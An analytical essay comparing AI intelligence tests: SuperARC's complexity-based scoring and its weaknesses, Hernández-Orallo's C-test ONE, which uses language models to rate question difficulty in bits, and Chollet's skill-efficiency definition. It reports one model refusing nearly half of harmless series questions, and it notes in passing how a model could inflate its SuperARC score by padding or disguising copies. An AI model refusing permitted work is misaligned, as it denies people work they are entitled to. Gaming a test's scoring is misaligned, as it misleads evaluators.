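The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) assigns a complexity of about 10 bits to a string that one machine in a thousand prints, and about 20 bits to a string that one in a million prints. This conversion relies on the coding theorem, which links algorithmic probability to Kolmogorov complexity (K) only up to a constant factor. That factor can matter for strings of a dozen digits, and CTM works only for very short strings. The counts also depend on the reference machine.

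There is some evidence that CTM measures something real. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people tried to produce random-looking sequences and, as measured by CTM, did so best at age 25. Hernández-Espinosa's team doesn't necessarily expect people to do well on SuperARC itself.

Each extra state multiplies the number of machines, so nobody can extend the table very far. For longer strings, the researchers use the Block Decomposition Method, or BDM, which cuts a string into blocks and looks up each one:

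BDM(x) = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ)

The sum runs over the different blocks xᵢ, and mᵢ is the number of times each appears. Suppose the blocks have 12 digits and the table gives 25 bits for 010101010101. An alternating string of 60 digits contains this block five times, so its BDM value is 25 + log₂ 5, or about 27 bits. If a string of 60 coin tosses splits into five different blocks, each with a table value of 35 bits, its BDM value is 175 bits.

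BDM can miss a pattern that connects different blocks. For example, the numbers from 0 to 15, written in binary with four digits each (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on), form a 64-digit string that a short program can print by counting. But if BDM divides the string into four-digit blocks, every possible block appears exactly once, and the string gets the highest BDM value possible for its length. The researchers acknowledge that BDM may handle patterns across block boundaries badly, that the choice of block size can change the ranking of strings, and that over long distances the method may have the same limitations as ordinary statistics.

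### The experiments

In one experiment, three time-series forecasting programs had to predict the last digit of binary strings. Some were "climbers", the researchers' term for strings that are much longer than others of about the same estimated complexity, such as a long alternating string. Lag-Llama got 70% of the climbers right, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. All three showed little ability to predict random strings.

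SuperARC uses CTM/BDM as its gold standard and claims that its theory can predict a sequence accurately "regardless of the string's complexity". This can't be true of coin tosses, because no method can predict the next result more than half the time. Zenil is more careful in Nautilus, where he requires the ideal system to predict only what isn't random.

In another experiment, language models had to write formulas or Python scripts that would reproduce sequences of whole numbers at three levels of complexity. The formulas became longer and less regular as the sequences became more complex, and the researchers infer that the models couldn't find the logic. But an ideal system's formulas would also grow, because a more complex sequence is by definition one whose shortest program is longer. The most complex group consisted of random-looking sequences, some of which may have had no logic to find.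 The drop in the models' accuracy as complexity rose is better evidence of a weakness, because a model can always reproduce a sequence by copying it.

ChatGPT also wrote programs for such sequences in seven languages, and most of the correct ones just printed the sequence. Printing satisfied the prompt, which called for code that produced the sequence, without explanations or comments, but didn't require a short program or a rule. These answers show what ChatGPT does by default, and it may be able to do much better. Changing its temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, made no difference.

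### The score

The figure of 0.042 comes from a separate test called SuperARC-seq, in which a model gets a whole sequence and has to supply a formula that reproduces it. The researchers used 100 short binary strings and 90 sequences of whole numbers, but based the main ranking on the binary strings alone. They say they used the simplest possible prompt and gave no worked examples to avoid helping the models.

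They sort the answers into four classes:

1. **Rule:** a correct formula that is neither a list of positions nor a copy.
2. **List of positions:** a correct formula that only says where the 1s are, such as "put a 1 in places 2, 3 and 7".
3. **Copy:** an instruction to print the string.
4. **Wrong:** anything that doesn't reproduce the string.

If ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers in the first three classes, the score is:

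φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Each δ is supposed to measure how well the correct answers in that class compress the strings. For a single answer:

δ = tanh(relative complexity of the string / relative complexity of the formula)

Relative complexity is a BDM value rescaled so that the simplest object of the same size gets 0 and the most complex gets 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. If the formula is as complex as the string, δ is tanh(1), or 0.762. A formula half as complex as the string gives 0.964, and one twice as complex gives 0.462. The researchers then take the harmonic mean of δ over all the answers in a class.

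ChatGPT-4.5 answered every question with a list of positions and had a δ₂ of 0.419, so its score is 0.419/10 = 0.042. Claude 3.5 found a rule for 6% of the strings and gave a list of positions for 14%:

φ = 0.06 × 0.449 + 0.14 × 0.428/10 = 0.033

Here are some of the results. The last column leaves out the divisions by 10 and 100:

| | Rules | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | φ | φ with equal class weights |
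|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI/BDM/CTM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 | 0.419 |
| o1-Mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 | 0.344 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 | 0.762 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 | 0.710 |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

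Fifteen of the 28 models got every string wrong. Claude 3.5 found six rules, Llama-4-Scout found one, and the other models found none. If each model answered once per string, that is seven rules in 2,800 answers.

ChatGPT-4.5 leads because of the class weights. Its δ of 0.419 means that its lists of positions were typically more than twice as complex, relative to their size, as the strings they described. Gemini's copies matched the strings in complexity, and with equal class weights Gemini would have beaten ChatGPT-4.5 easily. It is reasonable to reward models that do more than copy, as the researchers wanted to, but the factors of 10 and 100 are their own choice and don't follow from the theory. A usable target shouldn't depend on such choices. The target here is 1.000 whatever the weights, but the ranking of the models below it depends on them.

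### Where the 1.000 comes from

The top row combines AIXI with CTM and BDM. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can have tested it. Researchers can run CTM and BDM, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that this method "would achieve perfect scores in all categories" and excels "by design". Elsewhere they say their baseline searches for actual programs instead of relying on BDM estimates, but they don't report that search's score on the 100 strings.

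The number also looks assigned. Because tanh never reaches 1, a δ of 1.000 must be rounded, and δ rounds to 1.000 only if the string is at least 4.15 times as complex as the formula, relative to size. A method that was actually tested would have to reach about that ratio across the whole set of strings. The researchers describe 1 as a value that δ approaches under perfect compression.

Even a correct rule can't earn full marks on a very simple string. Suppose an alternating string has a relative complexity of 0.05, and the text of the rule "alternate 0 and 1" has a relative complexity of 0.5. The ratio is 0.1, so δ is only about 0.1. A string of all zeros has a relative complexity of 0, so every correct rule for it gets a δ of 0.

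Random strings have the opposite problem. A copy is usually about the best possible answer for them, but the formula gives a copy at most a hundredth of the marks. The researchers divide the binary strings in their experiments into climbers and random strings. Imagine a test with 50 strings of each kind, in which an ideal system finds a rule for every climber, with an average δ of 0.9, and copies the rest:

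target = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.762/100 ≈ 0.45

On this imaginary test, a model that scored 0.042 would have a gap of about 0.41. Measuring from 1.000 would more than double that gap, which is the same mistake as setting the target at a dollar in the coin game. SuperARC's 1.000 is the maximum its scoring formula allows, and nobody has shown that an optimal system could reach that score.

A clever enough system might get closer to 1.000 without finding patterns. Rescaling removes the effect of size from the complexity measure, which also removes much of the reward for a short formula. Adding a thousand spaces to a correct formula would make it more repetitive for its size, which would raise its δ unless the researchers removed the spaces before marking it. A model could also disguise a copy. For example, 101101 is 45 in binary, so "write 45 in binary" reproduces the string without listing its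 digits or positions. The published definitions would put this answer in the top class, which has a hundred times the weight of a copy. The proof that Solomonoff's method is optimal relies on the method favouring short programs, so it doesn't carry over to a score that rewards something else.

CTM and BDM are the top-ranked system in this test, and the researchers also use them to rank the strings by complexity and to measure the complexity of the answers. For very short strings, the CTM table is also an answer key, because it stores the programs that printed each string. Zenil and other researchers built the table by running programs, not by reading human text, so this isn't the kind of memorisation they criticise in language models. Still, they count a stored answer as ideal performance from CTM but as a failure to understand from a language model.

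### Did newer models get worse?

In April 2025, when the researchers had an earlier version of the paper, a press release, King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), reported that newer versions of the same models "occasionally" did worse than their predecessors. By 2026, the abstract by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues said that the latest versions "often regress". The scores in the published ranking do mostly fall:

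| | Earlier versions | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4o: 0.000; 4.5: 0.042 | 5 and 5.2: 0.000 |
| Claude | 3.5 and 3.7: 0.033 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and 4.5: 0.000 |
| Gemini | "Gemini": 0.008 | 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro: 0.000 |
| DeepSeek | "DeepSeek": 0.007 | R1-0528: 0.000 |
| Grok | 3: 0.001 | 4 and 4.1: 0.000 |
| Meta | "Meta": 0.000 | Llama-4-Scout: 0.004 |

In the researchers' results, Grok fell from two correct answers to none, although they write that every family except Grok got worse. Only Meta's family improved, assuming that the row labelled just "Meta" is the older model. ChatGPT's score didn't decline steadily either, since it rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 before falling.

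Gemini's score fell only from 0.008 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the earlier version copied every string correctly and the later one got every string wrong. Neither version found any rules, and neither did ChatGPT-4.5 or ChatGPT-5, since lists of positions aren't rules. Only the Claude family lost any rule-finding ability by this measure. That loss had happened by version 3.7, which found no rules but scored the same 0.033 as version 3.5 by listing more positions.

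The newer models can probably copy a short string of zeros and ones. GPT-4o is among the models with no correct answers here, yet in the KoLMogorov Test it often copied much longer sequences correctly. A 100% failure rate across models from several companies suggests a systematic cause. Perhaps these models always tried to find a rule and failed, or perhaps the marking procedure rejected the form of their answers. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but only the first concerns abstraction.

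If the models were trying to find rules, that would be close to what the researchers wanted. The few successful rules earned a δ of about 0.45. At that value, a model that always tried to find a rule would need to succeed only 1.7% of the time to outscore one that always copied. A model that tried and never succeeded would score below the copier, even though it had made a more serious attempt at the task.

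How the models took the test could greatly affect their scores. For example, a model that can run its own formula would notice if the output was wrong, and could at least fall back on a copy. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say the models used standard step-by-step generation with a limited context window, but they don't report the reasoning settings or tool access for the newer models. Without those details, we can't tell whether two versions of a model differed in ability or took the test under different conditions.

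Zenil thinks developers are optimising their models for tests designed around people, at the expense of deeper abilities. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues add that scores on human-centred tests and on SuperARC couldn't move in opposite directions if both measured the same ability, and conclude that SuperARC measures something distinct and arguably more fundamental. Their premise is sound, but a test with a marking problem would also disagree with other tests. To rule that out, someone would have to read the wrong answers and find real attempts at rules in them.

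Nautilus also reports that an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős, with the model supplying the main idea. Zenil responds that such systems are no longer just language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules of logic. He also admits he was surprised by how far pure language models have come, and says that the researchers who expected pattern matching and more data to be enough were "more right than I believed at the beginning". It therefore matters even more whether the systems that scored zero were pure language models or were connected to symbolic systems.

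### Resampling and whole-number sequences

To check that the ranking didn't depend on the particular strings, the researchers used a bootstrap, drawing 100 random samples of 25 strings from the same data, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score for each. They then did the same with samples of 50, 75 and 100 strings. As the samples grew, the average scores stayed stable and the range of likely values narrowed, which they interpret as a sign of robustness.

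For more than half the models, the bootstrap could hardly have given a different result. A model that gets all 100 strings wrong scores exactly 0 on every sample, and one that only copies scores almost the same on any sample. The range of likely values also normally narrows as samples get larger, by about half when their size quadruples. The bootstrap shows that a different selection from the same 100 strings would leave the scores about the same, but it doesn't test the effect of a different prompt, class weights, block size or way of recognising correct answers.

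The models gave more rules and scored clearly higher when the researchers included the 90 sequences of whole numbers as well as binary strings. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory. The models had probably seen famous sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers in training, along with their formulas, so they could recall a rule without working it out. The researchers therefore excluded these sequences from the main ranking.

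Memory is a plausible explanation, but whole numbers also give a solver more evidence of the rule behind a sequence. Even someone who has never seen the numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 can tell that they probably don't fit the rule "add the last two" by chance. Seven binary digits have only 128 possible arrangements, and few of those have a rule shorter than the digits themselves. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have tested new whole-number sequences that have clear rules but don't appear in any published collection.

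### The researchers' defence and a rival's criticism

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues anticipate the objection that BDM is only an approximation. They reply that the models fail mainly on short strings, where BDM is most accurate, and that the failures are too widespread for small errors in the complexity estimates to matter. The second point is convincing for the raw counts. Whether ChatGPT-5 reproduced a string doesn't depend on BDM, and correcting BDM would not turn its score of zero into a high one.

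The first point is weaker. The researchers rescale complexity because, they say, fixed overheads make the approximations less reliable for short sequences. The more serious doubts concern the class weights, the prompts and the target, and a more accurate version of BDM would not resolve them.

Their title calls SuperARC a test for artificial superintelligence, but they describe its coverage more modestly. They write that a system could excel at it while completely lacking social intelligence, common sense or goal-directed behaviour. They chose to test abstraction and prediction because these matter in science, where a good theory compresses many observations into a few laws. That choice is reasonable, but even a score of 1.000 would therefore not establish general intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which requires success in a wide range of environments.

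Two outside academics praised the 2025 version of the work in the press release from King's College London, Zenil's university. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, said the results fitted his view that these models aren't moving towards real intelligence. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing, thought BDM deserved further exploration.

Hernández-Orallo is much less impressed with SuperARC. He thinks it takes up much of the original C-test programme but leaves out the requirement that every item be unquestionable, which guarded against rival answers. His objections deserve attention because he helped create the C-test, but he makes them in the paper that introduces his own competing test.

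The digits 0110 can be continued in more than one way. The next digit is 0 if the rule is to repeat the block, but 1 if the rule is to start with 0 and keep adding a flipped copy of everything so far (0, 01, 0110, 01101001). This ambiguity is a problem for the experiment with the forecasters, where only one answer counted as correct. It affects SuperARC-seq much less, because the model is given the entire string and any formula that reproduces it is correct. But since SuperARC-seq doesn't require the model to predict unseen digits, its score measures prediction at best indirectly.

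Hernández-Orallo also objects that SuperARC treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and uses binary strings to exclude it. He regards using existing knowledge as part of intelligence, so he thinks a model's ability to recognise a famous sequence is worth measuring. He is not surprised that models mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence" in such a narrow setting. That describes the older models better than the newer ones, which mostly got the strings wrong.

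The disagreement is partly about what a test should reward. There is good reason to exclude rules a system could have memorised when testing whether it can discover a rule from scratch, but a test of how well it solves new problems would let it use everything it knows, as people do. Binary strings only make memorisation less likely, and Hernández-Orallo's third objection, that SuperARC uses a fixed inventory of sequences, applies to them too. The researchers call their framework open-ended and say they can easily generate new questions, yet they ranked all 28 models on the same 100 strings. They have published the full list, so future models may train on it. They also promise to update a public results table as new models appear, which would be more informative if they used fresh strings each time.

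## Can ability be measured on a scale with no top?

SuperARC has a maximum score that nobody has shown to be attainable, whereas C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo published as a preprint in October 2026, has no maximum. Each question has a difficulty measured in bits, and a model's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. The scale starts at zero, and testers can extend it by adding harder questions.

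As in the original C-test, the test-taker continues a series, and Kt measures the difficulty as a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. But the programs are now hints, written mostly in English, and a language model runs them.

### A language model as reference machine

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole hint. Hernández-Orallo shows the model the visible part of the series and then works out what the hint costs:

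cost of hint = −log₂ P(hint, given the visible terms)

If the measure had simply counted tokens, with a vocabulary of about 100,000, each token would have counted as about 17 bits, however predictable it was.

The model then reads the hint, reasons for as long as its budget allows and writes a continuation. Among all the hints that lead it to the right answer, the cheapest combination of hint and reasoning sets the difficulty:

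difficulty = minimum of (cost of hint + log₂ of tokens used)

If the best hint has a probability of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the model uses 1,024 (2¹⁰) tokens, the difficulty is 30 bits. The hint contributes 20 bits and the tokens contribute 10.

A solver that doesn't know the hint could try every possible one, starting with the most probable. At most 2²⁰ hints can have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ or higher. If the solver spends 1,024 tokens on each, the search takes up to 2³⁰ tokens, or about a billion. A 40-bit question needs a hint that is 1,024 times less probable, 1,024 times as many tokens, or a mixture of the two. In each case, the ten extra bits make the search 1,024 times as long.

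Using a language model also changes which questions are easy. The simple computer in the original C-test would have needed a long program to continue the sequence "William I, William II, Henry I". A language model can continue it with a hint of a few common words, or with no hint. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call SuperARC "human-agnostic", whereas Hernández-Orallo deliberately allows knowledge such as the order of English kings.

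### One question from start to finish

Hernández-Orallo's main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, a small model with 14 billion parameters. A second model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the questions.

For one question, Gemini had to combine three pieces of knowledge, starting from the theme of Michelin stars. It wrote a rule that cycles through a star rating, a basic taste and a day of the week, so the series begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The ratings start again after three stars, and the next two tastes are salty and bitter. Gemini checked the rule by running it again in a separate conversation, without seeing its first answer, and produced the same 70 terms.

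The next step was to check for rival answers. The shortest full statement of the rule that Hernández-Orallo's program found took 131.5 bits on Qwen3-14B. A rule that gives a different answer counts as a rival if it takes at most 20.6 bits more than that, which is the length of the shortest clause that adds an exception. With five terms visible, "repeat these five terms" took 138.9 bits, which is within the limit, so the question was still open to dispute. The test shows 13 terms because at that point the shortest alternative took 165 bits, which is over the limit and makes the question unquestionable.

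Qwen3-14B then had to produce the next 20 terms. Without a hint it went wrong at once, because the visible terms include only four tastes and it returned to "sweet" after "bitter". The hint "basic tastes" didn't help. "5 basic tastes" did, because it led the model to the missing one, umami. This hint cost 31.6 bits and the model used 1,184 tokens, which added 10.2:

difficulty = 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits

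Hernández-Orallo calls a question certified once the reference machine has produced the right continuation from some hint or rule. The full rule needed about 100 bits more than the winning hint, but the visible terms already reveal most of that rule. This follows the idea in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) that difficulty should depend on the complexity of the solution, not of the task. It avoids Υ's problem with complex environments in which it is easy to do well.

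Twelve language models were given the 13 terms and had three attempts each to predict the next five. They got 14 of the 36 attempts right. The most common wrong answer returned to "sweet", just as Qwen3-14B had done without a hint.

### How a weak model can certify questions that strong models fail

Gemini writes the rule before the series, so Qwen3-14B only has to follow the rule, which is much easier than working it out from the terms.

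Another question shows how large the difference can be. Each term consists of a snooker ball and a number. The fourth ball is brown, worth 4 points. Multiplying 4 by 4 gives 16, squaring that gives 256, adding its digits gives 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. Even results are halved, but 71 is odd, so the term is "brown 71".

The models saw 60 terms of this series. Nearly all continued the colours correctly, but none of the 36 attempts got the numbers right. Qwen3-14B also failed when given a short hint, but succeeded when given the full rule, using 290 bits and 6,000 tokens. The difficulty is therefore about 303 bits.

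The scale has no top in theory, but any one reference machine can certify questions only up to a certain difficulty, because it must be able to carry out the rule. Qwen3-14B, for example, failed to certify 20 of the 71 questions that had passed the earlier checks.

### Results with twelve models

Gemini wrote 151 questions. Of these, 107 were valid, 71 were unquestionable on Qwen3-14B and 51 were certified. Success fell steadily as difficulty rose:

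| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. This is good evidence for the method, because the difficulty ratings come from Qwen3-14B and not from the twelve models' own answers.

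Hernández-Orallo estimates a model's ability by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its results and finding the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50% success. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's entry and the strongest of the twelve models, scores about 160 bits, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 87 and the small model OLMo-2-7B about 9. He adds artificial data points at zero bits, twice as many as there are real questions, to keep each curve at full success there. Removing these points or doubling their number changes no model's estimated ability by more than 6 bits.

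He also compared these abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the ten models that appear in both, the rank correlation was +0.76. Some of this agreement is expected because the models range from small, cheap ones to the most powerful, and most reasoning tests would separate those two ends.

The theory's contribution is harder to isolate. Counting the characters in Gemini's original rule gave a correlation of −0.68 with success. The rule's full size in bits, without the visible terms, gave −0.69, and the data are too few to show that −0.79 is better than that. Adding the logarithm of the tokens improved the correlation by only 0.01, since the logarithm never contributed more than about 14 bits. Difficulty in bits had its clearest advantage over the character count on the harder half of the questions, where its correlation for the six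 strongest models was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the character count.

### What a bit of difficulty measures

A solver that tries hints blindly in order of probability must do 1,024 times as much searching as another to lead it by ten bits. The models in the test don't work that way. GPT-5.6 Sol could use at most 16,000 tokens per answer, or about 2¹⁴, yet it succeeds about half the time at 160 bits, where a blind search could take up to 2¹⁶⁰ tokens. It must be getting most of the rule from its knowledge and from the visible terms.

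Difficulty in bits therefore describes a search that nobody carries out. It puts questions in a useful order, but equal steps in bits may not correspond to equal steps in anything the models do. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing ability with the computing power used in training and answering, but leaves this for future work.

### Errors in the ratings

The ratings are upper bounds, because someone might find a working hint with fewer bits. The search is far from complete, because it relies on Gemini's suggestions and tests only a few of them. In one question, the series spells each month's name backwards, keeps the first three letters, and adds the month's number (yra1, yra2, hcr3). The hint "Month names reversed" worked, at 39.5 bits. The search also measured "Months spelled backwards" at 37.2 bits but never tested it.

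An error of two bits hardly matters, but some errors are larger. Two questions have ratings of about 240 bits because the rule that worked for Qwen3-14B spelled out whole lists, such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models can recall these lists, and they got 78% of their attempts right on one question and 61% on the other. Hernández-Orallo found lower values for both questions when he ran a longer search. Lower ratings for such questions would slightly lower the models' measured abilities.

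A question can also be easier than its rating because of how the test presents it. In a series rated at 201 bits, the test gave the models 60 terms, although 27 would probably have ruled out rival answers. By the 60th term, the series has begun to repeat in blocks of eight, so a model can copy the next five terms without finding the rule. Qwen3-14B had to produce twelve terms, the last four of which require the rule.

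Codes can produce the opposite error. A standard hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random, takes only a few words to name, so a series of hash values would get a low rating even though almost nobody could continue it. No such questions got into the test because Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash without running code and so can't certify them. A stronger reference machine with tools might be able to certify such questions, and testers would then need another way to exclude them.

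The check for rival answers also missed some. One series begins "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". The intended rule repeats the five words, so the next term is "6 mary", but the models continued the nursery rhyme, which is a reasonable answer that Gemini hadn't proposed. Hernández-Orallo found three such questions among the 51 after the results were in and kept them in the test. Without them, the correlation between difficulty and success strengthens to −0.84.

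### Refusals and cut-off answers

Hernández-Orallo counts a refusal as a wrong answer. This affects Anthropic's models most, especially Claude Fable 5.1, which refused 100 of 213 requests. He suspects that its safety filters misclassified the cryptic series as attempts to bypass its restrictions.

He therefore switched to versions in which another model answers any request the first refuses. For Fable, the other model supplied roughly two-fifths of the replies, so the published result measures the pair, not Fable alone. The original version got 86% of its answered questions right, more than any other model, but this overstates its ability because Anthropic's models mostly refused hard questions, with a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 for the rest.

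Answers that reached the token limit also counted as failures. GPT-5 nano reached its 8,000-token limit in about a third of its attempts. These failures affect the scores of particular models more than the overall pattern. When Hernández-Orallo left out the unanswered attempts by the three Anthropic models with a substitute, the correlation with difficulty stayed at −0.79.

### Changing the reference machine

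Hernández-Orallo repeated the ratings with two other reference machines. Qwen3-8B is a smaller model from the same family, and Phi-4-reasoning is about the size of Qwen3-14B but from a different developer. The abilities below are the midpoints between the difficulties at which each fitted curve crosses two-thirds and one-third, because a logistic curve crosses 50% halfway between them:

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
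|---|---|---|---|
| Unquestionable questions | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| Certified questions | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| Hardest certified question | 380 bits | 190 bits | 187 bits |
| Correlation of difficulty with success | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.72 |
| Ability of GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 239 bits | 152 bits |
| Ability of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 bits | 121 bits | 78 bits |
| Ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 bits | 125 bits | 98 bits |

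The twelve models rank in nearly the same order on each machine, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But neighbours in the ranking can swap places. For example, Haiku is ahead of Flash-Lite on Qwen3-14B but 20 bits behind it on Phi-4-reasoning.

Hernández-Orallo also tested whether the bits form a ratio scale, like length. A plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet, because the units share a zero and differ only by a fixed factor. He found that abilities measured on Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured on Qwen3-14B, while abilities measured on Phi-4-reasoning were about the same as on Qwen3-14B. The lines he fitted between the machines passed close to zero.

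If this holds, testers could convert results from one machine to another, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On Qwen3-8B, the six strongest models all have estimated abilities at or above the difficulty of the hardest certified question, so these estimates are extrapolations. The ratio between two models' abilities can also change a lot from machine to machine. Haiku's ability is 1.14 times Flash-Lite's on Qwen3-14B but 0.80 times on Phi-4-reasoning.

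Theory does not guarantee a stable conversion either. The invariance theorem limits the difference between two machines to the length of an interpreter. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), this holds for Kt only if the machines can also simulate each other in linear time, meaning that simulation multiplies the number of steps by at most a fixed factor. An interpreter that makes one language model behave exactly like another might have to list the other model's parameters. For Qwen3-14B, which Hernández-Orallo stored at four bits per parameter, that is about 56 billion bits, whereas the difficulties here are at most a few hundred. The agreement between machines is therefore an experimental result that has to be checked for each new machine. Hernández-Orallo warned in 2014 that the choice of machine can lead to "virtually any performance measure".

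He also checked whether a reference machine's ratings suit that machine best, using the 28 questions that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning had certified. Each machine's own ratings predicted its successes better than the other's did, clearly for Qwen3-14B and slightly for Phi-4-reasoning. The two sets of ratings worked about equally well for the twelve other models. A reference machine therefore shouldn't take its own test, but this experiment gives little reason to distrust the other models' results.

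All three machines could still share a bias. Gemini wrote the questions in English, and they draw mainly on Western culture, with themes such as British peerage, American states and nursery rhymes. In the Michelin question, one of the rivals that Gemini proposed used the six tastes of Ayurveda, or traditional Indian medicine. Its complexity as measured by Qwen3-14B was too high for it to block the question, but a model trained mainly on Indian texts might give a different result. Hernández-Orallo regards this as a limitation and says that testers can change the language and culture by choosing other models to write the questions and measure their complexity.

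### The hardest questions

A model's "supra-intelligence window" is Hernández-Orallo's term for the range in which it mostly fails. The window begins where the model's fitted curve falls to one-third and ends at the hardest certified question. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Qwen3-14B, it runs from about 190 to 380 bits.

Only ten questions lie in this range. The hardest is rated at 380 bits and the next two at 303, so the upper 77 bits of the range depend on a single question. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27% of its attempts right on the ten questions and solved two of them on most attempts. With so few questions, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so it could be succeeding more than half the time. The evidence of failure is stronger for individual questions, since there are seven that none of the six strongest models solved on most attempts.

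Nobody can check these ratings against a second machine yet, because only Qwen3-14B certified the ten questions. More questions would help, and Hernández-Orallo estimates that building and rating 100 valid ones with three reference machines would take about 130 hours on one modest graphics processor and cost about $140 for Gemini. To go much further up the scale, testers would need stronger reference machines that can carry out longer rules. He imagines a series of such machines, each covering a higher range than the last. The scale can keep growing only if testers can reliably convert bits measured with one machine into bits measured with the next.

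### Ability without a target

GPT-5.6 Sol's ability of 160 bits is 42% of 380 bits, but this percentage means very little because 380 bits is only the difficulty of the hardest question that Qwen3-14B has certified so far. If a stronger machine certified a 760-bit question on the same scale, the percentage would fall to 21%, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's ability hadn't changed.

Putting the ideal system on the scale doesn't give a useful measure of the gap either. A perfect solver would continue every unquestionable series correctly, however difficult. Its success rate would never fall to 50%, so its ability would be infinite. The gap would then be infinite for every real model, including both OLMo-2-7B at 9 bits and GPT-5.6 Sol at 160.

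C-test ONE also tests only the ability to continue series, not the ability to act. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, rated by the complexity of a winning strategy. For now, a tester can report that GPT-5.6 Sol is 73 bits ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at continuing series, as rated by Qwen3-14B, but can't say what fraction of the way to general intelligence either model has come.

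## How large is the gap when people are the reference?

Testers who take people as their reference can measure how well people do, call that 100%, and report a model's performance as a fraction of it. The best-known defence of this choice is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet, then at Google, argued that a human frame of reference is both legitimate and necessary.

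### Chollet's case against a universal target

Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, as physical fitness is. People who run fast probably also swim and throw better than average, so athletic tests would reveal a general factor behind the results. But that factor covers only what human bodies can do, and the fittest person alive would not survive on Venus. Similarly, people easily find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

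These examples show that people are specialised, which a universal scale could record with a low score. Chollet's argument about scope is harder to answer. By the No Free Lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if all problems have equal weight. A tester therefore has to favour some problems over others to rank systems. Legg and Hutter favour environments with short programs. Chollet favours tasks that matter to people, and admits that the value of any such scope is "entirely subjective". He therefore calls universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal. Leike and Hutter's results on bad priors give him some support, since Υ still requires a choice of which problems to favour, made through the reference machine.

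### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet also complains that most tests measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it on one task, he starts from the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and considers three quantities:

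- **Priors:** the share of the information in that program that the system already had at the start.
- **Experience:** the share that it picked up from practice.
- **Generalisation difficulty:** the share that even the best solution to the practice examples doesn't contain.

For a given level of skill, a system's score on a task is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. The full measure averages these scores over the tasks in the chosen scope, weighted by how much each task matters. For example, two systems might reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long, each learning 20 bits from practice. If the first started with 60 of the bits and the second with 10, their priors and experience add up to 0.8 and 0.3 of the solution's length, so the second system scores about 2.7 times as high.

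Chollet's measure still uses a good deal of algorithmic information theory. He counts program length on a fixed universal Turing machine, so his measure, like Υ, is uncomputable and depends on the choice of machine. He drops Υ's sum over all computable environments.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. Chollet wouldn't object much, because he wanted a definition that researchers could build a test on and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

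### The ARC tests and the charge of circularity

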